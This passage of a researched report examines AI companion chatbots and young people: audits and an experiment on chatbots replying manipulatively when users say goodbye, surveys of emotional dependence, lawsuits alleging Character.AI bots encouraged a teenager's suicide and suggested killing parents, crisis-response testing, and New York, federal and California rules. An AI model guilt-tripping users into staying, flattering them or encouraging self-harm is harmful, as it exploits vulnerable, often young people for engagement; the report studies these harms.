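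On average, the five apps replied manipulatively to 37.4% of goodbyes, but most users leave without saying goodbye. Only 11.5% of 20,810 real conversations on Flourish included a farewell. If users of the five apps said goodbye equally often, about 4% of their conversations would include a manipulative reply. Heavy users would probably get more of these replies, since more than half of the longest conversations included a farewell.

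The audit does not show that the companies designed these replies. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may cling because that is its role. The replies could have the same effect on a teenager trying to go to bed whether or not the companies designed them.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by asking 1,161 American adults to talk to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

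| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A pretense of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it existed only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

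All five messages kept people in the conversation longer, though by less than a minute and a half on average. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, while anger led some people to write back and object. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. In another experiment, manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app.

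Guilt did not explain why people stayed, which is unsurprising after only 15 minutes with a chatbot they had just started using. A teenager who has confided in the same character for months may respond differently. De Freitas predicts that these tactics would work better on people who are more attached, and the guilt in the Reddit posts is consistent with that. But the participants in the Jessie experiment had an average age of 42, so it is unknown how well the tactics work on a lonely 14-year-old.

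### The most emotionally reliant young people

Surgo Health's survey gives some idea of which young people are most at risk of dependence. In October and November 2025, the company questioned 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 in English and Spanish, online and by telephone, and sorted them by how they used AI. It classed 9%, or about 120 people, as "emotionally entangled superusers", its term for emotionally vulnerable young people who turned to AI for connection and help coping when they lacked support offline.

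Young people who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely to be in this group, according to MindSite News. Those who felt put down by their parents were also among the heaviest users. Part of the connection exists because Surgo defines the group partly by vulnerability and a lack of support. The survey also does not show whether bullying came before heavy use.

Despite their name, the superusers used AI less often than two other groups, one that used it mainly to build skills and another that used it out of curiosity. This ranking comes from the Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026), a press release from a suicide-prevention charity that worked on the research. A parent or app that monitored only hours of use would therefore flag many teenagers who were doing well.

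Surgo's second report covers the 12% who had used generative AI for mental health struggles. This is a share of those with such struggles in the charity's press release but of all respondents in other accounts, so the group had at most about 160 people. In The Jed Foundation's *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, 65% of them said they turned to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in.

Half of these users felt neutral or negative about the support, and a third wished they had not used AI for it. Yet *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that 69% called it helpful. Both results could be accurate if the help was real but brief. One respondent felt a little better afterward but compared the support to a small bandage on a huge wound.

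The 37% who used AI instead of seeking professional help were more likely to feel neutral or negative about it than those who combined the two. They may have had worse problems from the start, or lacked someone who could correct a chatbot's bad advice. Many may also have had no care to give up, so AI did not necessarily replace anything. The 37% is much larger than the 7.9% of OxWell's users who had used only AI, probably because OxWell also counted friends, family and websites as support.

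AI had not encouraged 41% of users to seek professional help or contact a crisis service. MindSite News describes this as chatbots failing "41% of the time", but the figure counts users, not conversations. Someone who confided in ChatGPT 50 times and got one suggestion to see a therapist would count among the other 59%. But some of the 41% may have had problems that did not require professional help. The Jed Foundation, apparently using the same survey, puts the share at about one in three, so 41% should not be taken as precise.

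### Marginalization or lack of support

Surgo's results do not suggest that belonging to a marginalized group in itself raises the risk of dependence. Hispanic young people who used AI were more likely than others to be emotionally entangled, but The Jed Foundation reports that Black AI users were more likely than others to be in the optimistic group that used AI to build skills. Frequent emotional use is evidently different from entanglement, since 18% of Black respondents used AI for emotional support at least weekly, compared with 6% of White respondents.

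Among LGBTQ respondents, 47% had never used AI or were anxious, infrequent users, compared with 31% of the whole sample. In Surgo's data, respondents in financial difficulty were only slightly more likely to be emotionally entangled than respondents overall (12% compared with 9%).

The evidence on lack of support is more consistent. Young people whose caregivers had not supported them when they asked for help, or who did not know that they could get professional help, were two to three times as likely to use AI for their mental health. Fordham Now reports that 92 undergraduates rated AI's support below that of family, friends and professionals, but those with less supportive families rated it higher. These results fit the finding that adolescents who preferred a friend-like chatbot had weaker family relationships. All three findings concern how attractive or common AI support is, rather than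 dependence on it.

Lack of support therefore seems to predict risk better than identity does, but the two are hard to separate. A trans girl may have little support because her parents reject her for being trans. Comparing her only with equally unsupported teenagers would hide that effect of being trans. Adjusting for bullying and loneliness may have hidden a similar effect in the OxWell figures.

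A lack of support is not enough to cause dependence either, since LGBTQ respondents in the Rithm survey felt less supported than others but were less dependent on AI. Among people who use companions, the outcome may depend on their state of mind when they start. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in romantic relationships with AI for *The AI Amplifier Effect*, and concluded that the AI tended to intensify whatever emotional state they were already in. If that also applies to teenagers, the same companion could help one feel steadier but leave another more isolated.

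To separate the effects of identity and support on dependence, researchers would have to follow marginalized and other teenagers who already use companions, with well-supported and poorly supported teenagers in both groups, and see who becomes dependent. Surgo's group of about 120 entangled users is too small to divide that way. Studying disabled and neurodivergent young people would require an even larger sample. Kim and colleagues had only 15 autistic adolescents among their 284, too few to show whether a friend-like chatbot appeals more or less to autistic adolescents than to others.

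## Missed crises, generic advice and biased answers

The most serious mistake a companion can make is to miss a crisis or make it worse. Character.AI and Google settled the best-known lawsuits over teenagers' deaths before trial, so no court decided whether a chatbot caused any of those deaths. Chatbots can also give advice that is kind but wrong for the person asking, and they may give worse answers to some groups of young people than to others.

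### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in early 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. As Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, she alleged that the company's weak safeguards let her son form an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, which led him to withdraw from his family. She also alleged that the app did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. According to court documents, a chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it moments before his death.

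"Come home" is an ordinary line in a romantic role-play, but a boy who is thinking of suicide can take it to mean dying, and a filter that looks for explicit words would miss it. The documents are evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but they can't establish whether the boy would have lived without the chatbot.

In May 2025 the Florida court allowed part of the case to go ahead, according to Tech Policy Press. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim, so the ruling was not a finding against the company. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the suit. The judge said she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. That account comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by FIRE, a free-speech group that filed a brief supporting the company's request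 for an immediate appeal.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The Associated Press (2026) found no terms in the court documents. JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit. That period ended in the spring.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Thornton, Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023, a few months before Setzer. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, told her story to CBS News, which reported that Google's and Apple's app stores had until recently rated Character.AI as safe for children aged 12 and over. The family's suit is one of two in Colorado on behalf of children who, according to the plaintiffs, died by suicide or suffered sexual abuse after using the app. Juliana did use the app, but its responsibility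 for her death is an allegation.

Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* links Juliana's case to the January settlements. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reports that at the end of July, Character.AI and Google told Colorado judges that they had signed settlement agreements with minors there and were waiting for approval. Those agreements probably include one with her family.

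The third case, which does not involve a death, concerns J.F., a 17-year-old in Texas whose parents limited him to two hours of free screen time a day. According to the complaint, summarized in Tech Policy Press' *A.F. Et Al. v. Character Technologies, Et Al* (2024), Character.AI convinced him that this limit was child abuse, belittled him when he complained, and suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable response. Bloomberg Government's *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024) adds that J.F. is autistic and that the family accused the chatbots of encouraging him to harm himself. Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC* links this case, too, to the January settlements, which needed a judge's approval. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

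Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy could delay or reduce any settlement money the company still owes, though Google is also a party to the agreements. A buyer called Smirks and Pangs has since won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for December 7 and 8.

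Regulators have not proved wrongdoing by Character.AI either. Several states began investigating the company after Garcia sued, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes their findings as "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

Courts may still rule on similar claims about general-purpose chatbots. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, and that many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. Families who blame ChatGPT for deaths are also suing in San Francisco, KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

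### What individual cases can show

A single case can prove that a type of failure is possible. If the saved messages are authentic, they show that a chatbot could stay in character while a boy was in danger, which is enough to disprove any claim that the safeguards always work. The case can also help engineers identify a cause to look for elsewhere, such as role-play that continues when it should stop.

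Individual cases can't show how common such failures are. According to De Freitas, Character.AI had 28 million active users, and in a group that large some people would die by suicide even if the app affected nobody. Only a comparison with similar people who did not use it could reveal an effect. JURIST reports that Setzer was already struggling with his mental health, so his distress may have come before his attachment to the chatbot.

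The cases also cannot show whether marginalized young people are in more danger than others. J.F.'s autism may have made him take the chatbot more literally, or left him with fewer friends to contradict it, but a teenager who is not autistic could also have resented the screen limit and believed what the chatbot told him.

Lawsuits also cover only cases of harm, so they leave out people like the 30 students who told Maples and her colleagues that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, makes a related objection to strict liability, under which a company can be liable without having been negligent. Garcia wanted the court to apply this rule. McGinnis argues that courts see the injury but not the benefits, and could discourage systems that do more good than harm. His argument depends on the benefits being large, and trials have so far found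 that companions have little lasting effect on loneliness. Even under strict liability, Garcia would have had to prove that the chatbot caused her son's death.

### A survey of harmful experiences

Surveys can indicate how common bad experiences are, if respondents understand the questions in the same way. Cyberbullying researchers Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin asked 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about 13 kinds of harmful or unsafe interaction with chatbots, and 47.1% reported at least one, according to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*.

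The university sometimes describes the 47.1% who had a harmful experience as a share of all teenagers surveyed and sometimes as a share of chatbot users. Only 60.2% of the teenagers had ever used a chatbot, so the first reading would mean that about 78% of users had a harmful experience, and the second that about 28% of all teenagers did. The second reading is more likely, since Hinduja refers to "nearly half of young users".

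The 13 items vary widely in seriousness. In the most common, reported by nearly a third, a chatbot had asked for personal information in a way that made the teenager uncomfortable. About 23% felt manipulated or pressured, and 17% said a chatbot had shared false information about them. Others had felt monitored or pressed to reveal secrets. Between 13% and 19% said a chatbot had encouraged behavior with real consequences, including illegal acts, risky activities and self-harm or suicidal thoughts. A teenager who disliked being asked which school she went to and one whom a chatbot encouraged to harm himself would each count once toward the 47.1%.

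Even the items on dangerous encouragement are hard to interpret. If at least 13% of users had a chatbot encourage self-harm or suicidal thoughts, that would be about one in 13 American teenagers. Some of these replies were probably as bad as they sound. But 85% of users said they used chatbots for entertainment, so some of the encouragement reported may have been fictional dialogue, such as a villain urging the hero to rob a bank. The survey would need to separate advice to the user from lines in a story, and role-play can blur the two, as it may have for Setzer.

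Some teenagers may also have ticked boxes without reading them. Suppose that 5% of respondents tick every item and that 9% of the rest have really had a particular experience. The survey would then report about 13.6%, roughly 1.5 times the true rate. Such errors would raise the reported rate for every item. The survey's figures for why teenagers used chatbots are also unusually high. About 30% of all teenagers (49.2% of users) named emotional or mental health support, compared with 12% in Pew's survey. Broad wording could also explain that gap.

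The differences between groups were the opposite of what the researchers expected. Boys, White teenagers and heterosexual teenagers reported many of the harms more often, although earlier research had found that LGBTQ young people faced more risk online. Use did not differ meaningfully by sexual orientation, so differences in who had tried a chatbot do not fully explain the gap. LGBTQ teenagers may be more careful with AI, which would fit the low rates of risky behavior in the Rithm survey, or they may use it for different things. The youngest respondents, aged 13, reported several harms more often than older ones, including encouragement toward self-harm. They may be easier to influence, or more likely to answer carelessly.

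### Testing how chatbots answer in a crisis

Researchers can avoid the problems of memory and wording by messaging chatbots directly and judging the replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this with ChatGPT. The Jed Foundation's *When AI Hurts the Youth It Claims to Help* reports that more than half of 1,200 prompts produced harmful content, including encouragement of self-harm, suicide planning, disordered eating and drug use. De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps also often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm.

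The ChatGPT result is a share of the prompts that the testers chose, so it does not mean that half of teenagers in a crisis would receive a harmful reply. Blunt requests for dangerous information will produce a different rate from vague messages about feeling hopeless. OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT's models, and the same prompts could now produce a much lower rate or a higher one.

Single prompts also don't test for the danger Garcia alleged, which built up over many conversations in her son's long relationship with his chatbot. A more realistic test would send the chatbot weeks of friendly messages from an invented teenager, introduce signs of distress gradually, and check whether the replies recognized them and encouraged contact with a person. Testers would have to repeat this many times, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently on different days.

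Even a low failure rate is also dangerous for someone who confides often. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 2% of the conversations in which a user mentions suicidal thoughts. A teenager who has one such conversation has a 2% chance of a bad reply. If she has 50, and each is independent of the others, her chance of at least one bad reply is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). Failures are probably not independent, since a chatbot that responds badly to her once may keep doing so. They would therefore be concentrated among fewer users, who would each receive several bad replies.

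Even a low failure rate could affect many people. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 0.15%, discussed suicide with it each week, according to JURIST. A failure rate of 2% per person would affect 24,000 people of all ages every week.

Refusing to talk about suicide would not solve the problem, because a companion that is affectionate for months and then suddenly replies with a helpline number may seem to reject the user during a crisis. De Freitas lists inconsistent crisis responses among the features that could make a user's attachment less secure, and recommends removing them. The helpline still matters, since 41% of people in Surgo's survey who used AI for mental health said it had not encouraged them to get such help. But tests should also check whether a chatbot keeps a warm tone while directing the user to a person, and whether it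 suggests someone the user can safely call, since fear of the police or an involuntary hospital stay keeps some LGBTQ young people from getting care.

### Advice that ignores circumstances

A reply can pass every crisis test and still do harm if it suits most people but not the person who asked. Lissak and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *The Colorful Future of LLMs*, using Reddit posts by queer young people. They collected answers from eight language models, including ChatGPT, and had people judge the answers with a questionnaire designed for the purpose.

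The models' replies were supportive and inclusive and scored higher than those written by humans, but they were generic. The researchers found that they lacked reliability, empathy and personalization. According to Shekarchi and colleagues' summary of the results, the advice was most likely to be unreliable for young people from conservative backgrounds.

In a hypothetical example, a 16-year-old girl tells a chatbot that she is gay, is tired of hiding it and wants to tell her parents. The chatbot praises her courage, suggests that she pick a calm moment and adds that parents sometimes need time. This is good advice if her parents are likely to be surprised but loving. But if they have said they would throw a gay child out, and she has no money and nowhere else to stay, following it could leave her homeless.

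A better reply would start by asking how her parents talk about gay people, whether she depends on them for housing and school fees, and where she could go if the conversation went badly. Depending on her answers, the chatbot might suggest that she first tell an aunt or a friend she trusts, and wait to tell her parents until she is less dependent on them. It could do this without treating her wish to be honest as a mistake.

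Generic advice may do more harm than its average quality suggests, because the people it suits least may be the most likely to ask for it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 gay teenagers have parents who would react dangerously. All 10 ask a chatbot, but only 30 of the other 90 do, because the remaining 60 have someone else to ask. Then 10 of the 40 who ask, or a quarter, could be harmed by following advice that would be safe for nine in ten gay teenagers. Raters who judged only the tone of the replies would miss this risk, because the replies to all 40 were equally kind.

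A chatbot could also make the opposite error and assume that every religious family is dangerous. That would repeat a prejudice, and might dissuade a teenager from confiding in parents who would have accepted her. A teenager who is being abused may need the chatbot to believe her, but the complaint in J.F.'s case alleges that a chatbot treated an ordinary household rule as abuse. Asking what happened before taking sides would help in both situations.

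Lissak and colleagues found that a specially written prompt improved the answers, which suggests that part of the problem lay in the models' instructions rather than their abilities. They also proposed a chatbot that asks for context before it advises. But giving that context is risky for someone who is not out. To get good advice, the girl has to type that she is gay, that her parents are hostile and that she depends on them, and a parent who later opened the chat would see all of it.

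The eight models are now obsolete, so the study is useful mainly as a description of how advice can go wrong. Newer chatbots remember more, but this helps only if a teenager has mentioned her parents' views and the chatbot uses the information at the right moment. In November 2026, Shekarchi and colleagues still concluded that current tools give LGBTQ young people generic responses. Of the studies of LGBTQ young people in their review, only the one by Lissak and colleagues compares different language models, so the review's conclusion may describe some tools that few people still use.

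A more recent study in the same review does suggest that the problem persisted after those models. Fifteen LGBTQ teenagers examined Roo, a chatbot from the sexual health organization Planned Parenthood, and found weaknesses in its tone, inclusiveness and content for transgender people. Planned Parenthood then worked with them to improve these areas. Roo is built for sexual health questions and is not a companion, so a general-purpose chatbot might do better or worse on the same questions.

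Shekarchi and colleagues found that the tools performed poorly outside North America and Western Europe. Advice to speak to a school counselor or join a local LGBTQ group helps only where both exist and are safe. In a country that punishes gay sex, following that advice could expose a teenager to the police.

### Differences between groups

A chatbot is biased if it gives some people worse replies to the same problem because of their race, gender, disability or way of writing. Researchers can measure this by sending a message many times, changing only one detail, and asking people to rate the replies without knowing which version was sent. To test for dialect bias, they would rewrite the message in, for example, African American English, keeping its meaning and not stating the writer's race.

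Such a test needs many replies. Suppose raters find 30 of 200 replies (15%) to a Black girl dismissive, and 16 of 200 replies (8%) to a White girl who sent the same message. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 13 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With the same percentages but only 50 replies to each girl, the interval would include zero. Raters would also have to judge how good each reply is, not just whether the replies match, because a good answer to a trans boy who is being bullied may differ from a good answer to his classmate.

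Users' opinions are less direct evidence. In RAND's first survey, Black respondents rated chatbot advice lower. Brown University School of Public Health (2025) takes this as a sign of "possible gaps in cultural competency", meaning that the chatbots may have understood Black users' lives less well. The lower ratings may also reflect harder problems, higher expectations, or less help in acting on the advice. Only about 140 people in the survey had used AI for such advice, so the number of Black users was small.

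In Florida Atlantic University's survey, by contrast, White teenagers generally reported more negative interactions than other groups. Both results could be accurate, because a bland reply that misses the point of a message about racism is unhelpful but would not count as any of the harms the university listed, such as pressure to reveal secrets.

Bias against LGBTQ people is better documented, according to Shekarchi and colleagues, who list language model output, content moderation and facial recognition among its sources. But these sources cover much more than supportive conversations, and a model that writes stereotyped stories about gay men might still comfort a gay teenager well.

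For disabled young people, researchers could compare the answers to three versions of a message: one that names the diagnosis, one that describes the same difficulties without naming it, and one that does neither. This would show whether users have to disclose a condition to get relevant advice, as some autistic adults have felt. It could also help show whether a teenager like J.F. gets different answers because he is autistic, or gets the same answers as everyone else but is affected differently by them.

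## Bans on companions for minors and who loses access

From January 1, 2027, New York will ban chatbots from acting as companions to anyone under 18. A bill before the U.S. Senate would go further and bar minors from using AI companions entirely. People aged 18 to 21, who ask chatbots for mental health advice more often than younger teenagers do, would keep access under both measures, though they might have to prove their age.

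A ban on AI companions for minors has to define what it covers and set an age limit and a penalty. The definition matters most to isolated young people because many of them confide in general-purpose chatbots. They could move to ChatGPT if the ban covers only apps like Replika, but if it covers any chatbot that responds to feelings, OpenAI would have to end such conversations with minors or keep minors out. Large fines may lead companies to restrict more than the law requires.

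### New York's ban on features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on October 28, 2026. It lets minors keep using chatbots but forbids companies from offering them 12 "unsafe" features. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies the ban to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including ChatGPT and Gemini. Chatbots for customer service, research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else.

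Some of the banned features are plainly dangerous, such as promoting suicide, producing sexual content or encouraging a child to avoid help. Others make a chatbot seem like a friend. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal relationship, present opinions as its own, flatter the user, or ask about emotions beyond what the user's message calls for. It also may not use health or other personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

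New York's law thus removes much of the memory and stable personality that, according to Namvarpour and colleagues, make a companion seem like a person. The resulting chatbot resembles the transparent one that few adolescents chose in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Those who preferred the friend-like chatbot were more stressed and anxious, so vulnerable teenagers may lose the most under the law. Whether that harms or protects them depends on how months of warm replies affect them, which the experiment did not measure.

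Bans will probably make some useful conversations unlawful. One lesbian adult practiced coming out to a chatbot that played her brother. A 16-year-old in New York could not do the same, because the chatbot would be presenting itself as human.

The memory rule could also make advice worse. Suppose a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that her parents would throw out a gay child, and asks on Wednesday how to come out. Unless she repeats what she said, the chatbot has to answer without using that information. If a boy mentions suicide on Sunday and asks about homework on Monday, the chatbot is not allowed to use what he said to check on him. The text makes no exception for safety. But a chatbot that cannot bring up old secrets is less likely to reveal them to a brother who borrows the phone.

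The rule offers less protection from companies. In *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, LaCasse quotes Hochul as saying that chatbots may no longer "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health. The law forbids chatbots to use old information in conversation, but that does not require companies to delete it.

Several of the categories are vague. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, says it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. For example, "You were brave to tell someone" could be kindness or flattery. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each affected minor as one violation, an update that made a chatbot flatter 10,000 minors could cost its maker up to $250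 million. A company facing that risk might remove nearly all warmth from its replies to minors or exclude them entirely, though the law requires neither.

Companies can offer the banned features only to users they have verified as adults, so adults who refuse an age check will also get the restricted version.

### The GUARD Act's ban on access

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would require companies to bar minors from using AI companions, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. It makes no exception for teenagers whose parents approve. Companies would also have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult, so a 17-year-old would lose access to an established companion as soon as the law took effect.

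Senators narrowed the definition of a companion in committee. The original bill covered chatbots that gave human-like responses and were designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. In the amended bill, a companion must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". It must also meet at least one of two conditions: it shows lasting affection or engages with the user's emotional disclosures, or it keeps up a persistent character and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

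Replika clearly fits this definition, but ChatGPT is a harder case. A pupil who asks it about algebra is not using a companion. If she writes that she cries every night, she is making an emotional disclosure, and a court might have to decide whether a sympathetic reply simulates emotional interaction. One sympathetic conversation might be enough to meet the definition if "sustained" applies only to the relationship and not to the interaction, which is unclear. OpenAI could avoid the problem by making ChatGPT refuse to discuss feelings with minors, but this would mainly affect pupils who use it for support, because they would lose that support.

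The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). That allowed the full Senate to consider it (Duball, *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*), but the bill is not law.

Other child-safety bills are competing with the GUARD Act for time. In *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, Mollenkamp (2026) reports that senators hope to pass one of them as part of the annual defense bill. That measure, also sponsored by Hawley, concerns lawsuits over child sexual exploitation and would not ban companions. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes four more proposals, some about chatbots, that conflict with a package the House has passed. If the GUARD Act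 has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's rules without a ban

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates AI companions but still lets minors use them. According to Feinstein and Floyd's *SB 243*, the law covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". ChatGPT can arguably meet those needs even if OpenAI did not design it to. The Future of Privacy Forum warns in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* that companies may remain unsure whether the law covers general-purpose chatbots.

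California law requires AI companion companies to have and publish a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. Companies must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. They must also prevent sexually explicit material. Individuals can sue for damages of at least $1,000.

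These rules take little away from an isolated teenager, but some may not have much effect. The Reddit posters who grieved for their companions already knew they were talking to AI, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot for 20 minutes every night may never see a reminder that appears every three hours.

California's legislature also passed a stricter bill, *AB 1064* (2025), which would have kept companions from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or putting flattery above accuracy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, writing that it might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because a language model's answers vary and no company can guarantee that a chatbot will never give a bad one. Excluding minors would have been the safest way to comply. New York's law carries a similar risk,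 since it covers a banned feature that appears "at any point" in a conversation.

California took a different approach in 2026. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on September 10, will make companies assess how their chatbots could harm children, document their efforts to prevent that harm and undergo an independent audit. It also bars emotionally manipulative behavior, according to Gluck, but relies more than New York's law on companies assessing and testing their own products.

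| Rule | Status | What minors lose | Does it reach general-purpose chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's S 9051 | In force from January 1, 2027 | Friend-like features, memory of personal matters, harmful content | Yes |
| GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee | All access to AI companions | Possibly, when users confide in them |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Sexually explicit content | Uncertain |
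| Character.AI's own policy | In effect since late 2025 | Open-ended chat with its characters | No |

### Character.AI's removal of minors

Character.AI removed minors from its main product before any of these laws required it to. In October 2025, while families were suing the company, it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by late November. Until then it limited their daily chat time.

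Some of these teenagers were probably upset, as adult Replika users were when Replika removed erotic role-play. Others may have been glad of a reason to stop. Namvarpour and colleagues found posts by teenagers who wanted to quit but could not, and a company's ban does not rely on their willpower.

Whether the removal made teenagers safer depends on where they went next. When De Freitas and colleagues audited how companions reply to users who say goodbye, 26.5% of Character.AI's replies were manipulative, compared with 59% of PolyBuzz's. At those rates, 1,000 teenagers who each said goodbye to a Character.AI character once a night would receive 265 manipulative replies a night. If half of them gave up companions and the other half moved to PolyBuzz, the total would rise to 295. By this measure, the removal would do more harm than good if more than about 45% of the teenagers moved to PolyBuzz.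 It would do good if they turned to friends, or to an app like Flourish, which never replied manipulatively in the audit.

Researchers could measure the effects of the age limit by comparing 17-year-old users who lost open-ended chat with 18-year-olds who kept it, tracking both groups' loneliness, sleep and use of other chatbots from before the change. The two groups are similar in most other ways, so a gap that opened after November 2025 would probably be due to losing open-ended chat. Teenagers who lied about their age would make the comparison less accurate.

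### The case for bans

Bereaved parents have made the most powerful case for bans. At the signing in New York, Hochul read from a letter by a California mother whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after telling a chatbot, but not his parents, about his intentions. California named SB 1119 "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine, a teenager from the state who died in 2025. His parents say that ChatGPT coached him toward suicide. In a statement from Senator Padilla's office, they said that companies had released these chatbots on children with inadequate protections.

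These parents can describe what a family cannot see, and they are right that no later improvement can undo a death. But their cases do not show that a ban would prevent more deaths than narrower rules would. The boy in the letter had told no one at home, so a chatbot that handles suicidal messages safely might have helped him more than having no chatbot.

Common Sense Media sponsored California's vetoed bill and praised New York's law. Its coalition argued that companies design chatbots to keep children engaged, and that companion features now appear in products not meant for companionship. The second point is a good reason to define companions broadly, because a ban on Character.AI alone would miss most of the chatbots young people confide in. Common Sense Media also produced the survey figures its allies cite most often, so it is both a source of evidence and a campaigner.

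Some politicians have stretched those figures. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), which announced the GUARD Act, quotes Senator Chris Murphy as saying that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". His figure is close to the share of teenagers in Robb and Mann's survey who had ever tried a companion. Only 33% had used one for any kind of social interaction or relationship, and those teenagers may also have had plenty of friends.

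More than 300 mental health practitioners endorsed New York's bill, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for it. Their support indicates professional concern but is not evidence of what the law will do. Hochul was campaigning for reelection when she signed the bill.

*From bans to recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief by the law professor Gaia Bernstein (2026), treats AI companions as a threat to public health, particularly children's. A public-health approach involves looking at harm across a whole population and trying to make the product safer, instead of leaving each family to prove its case in court.

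Recalls leave alternatives available that a ban would remove. When a regulator recalls a faulty car seat, parents can still buy other car seats, and the manufacturer can sell a repaired version. If regulators treated chatbots the same way, an isolated teenager might lose one companion but could move to a safer one. Regulators would first need a way to tell which chatbots were faulty. Injury figures can reveal a faulty car seat, but surveys of harmful conversations mix dangerous advice with minor discomfort, and lawsuits do not show how often harm occurs.

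Supporters can also argue that vulnerable young people would gain the most from a ban. In Surgo's survey, those who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely as others to be emotionally entangled with AI, and adolescents with worse family relationships were more drawn to the friend-like chatbot. If companions cause serious harm, much of it probably falls on these groups. But they may also have the fewest alternatives, so a ban could both help and hurt them more than other users. In a hypothetical example, a ban protects 5 in 100 isolated users from dependence but takes away the only support of another 8, while among well-supported users it protects 1 in 100 and leaves nobody without support.

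Trials suggest that minors may lose only a modest benefit under a ban, since companions reduced loneliness no more than a one-sentence journal or word games did. But these trials are weak evidence for a ban, because they also found no lasting social harm, and they recruited adults and university students. Under-18s who have nobody else might benefit more than those participants did, or be harmed more.

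### The case against bans

The opponents who have published the most detailed objections also have their own interests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a digital rights group that campaigns against mandatory age checks. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank with funding from technology companies, and R Street is a free-market think tank.

Critics' most common objection is that bans cover too much. Before senators narrowed the GUARD Act, the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that it could stop a pupil from asking a chatbot for help with algebra or a teenager from using one to return a purchase. The algebra example was plausible because a chatty homework helper might have counted as encouraging interpersonal interaction. The shopping example was weaker because the bill already exempted chatbots that could handle only a narrow task.

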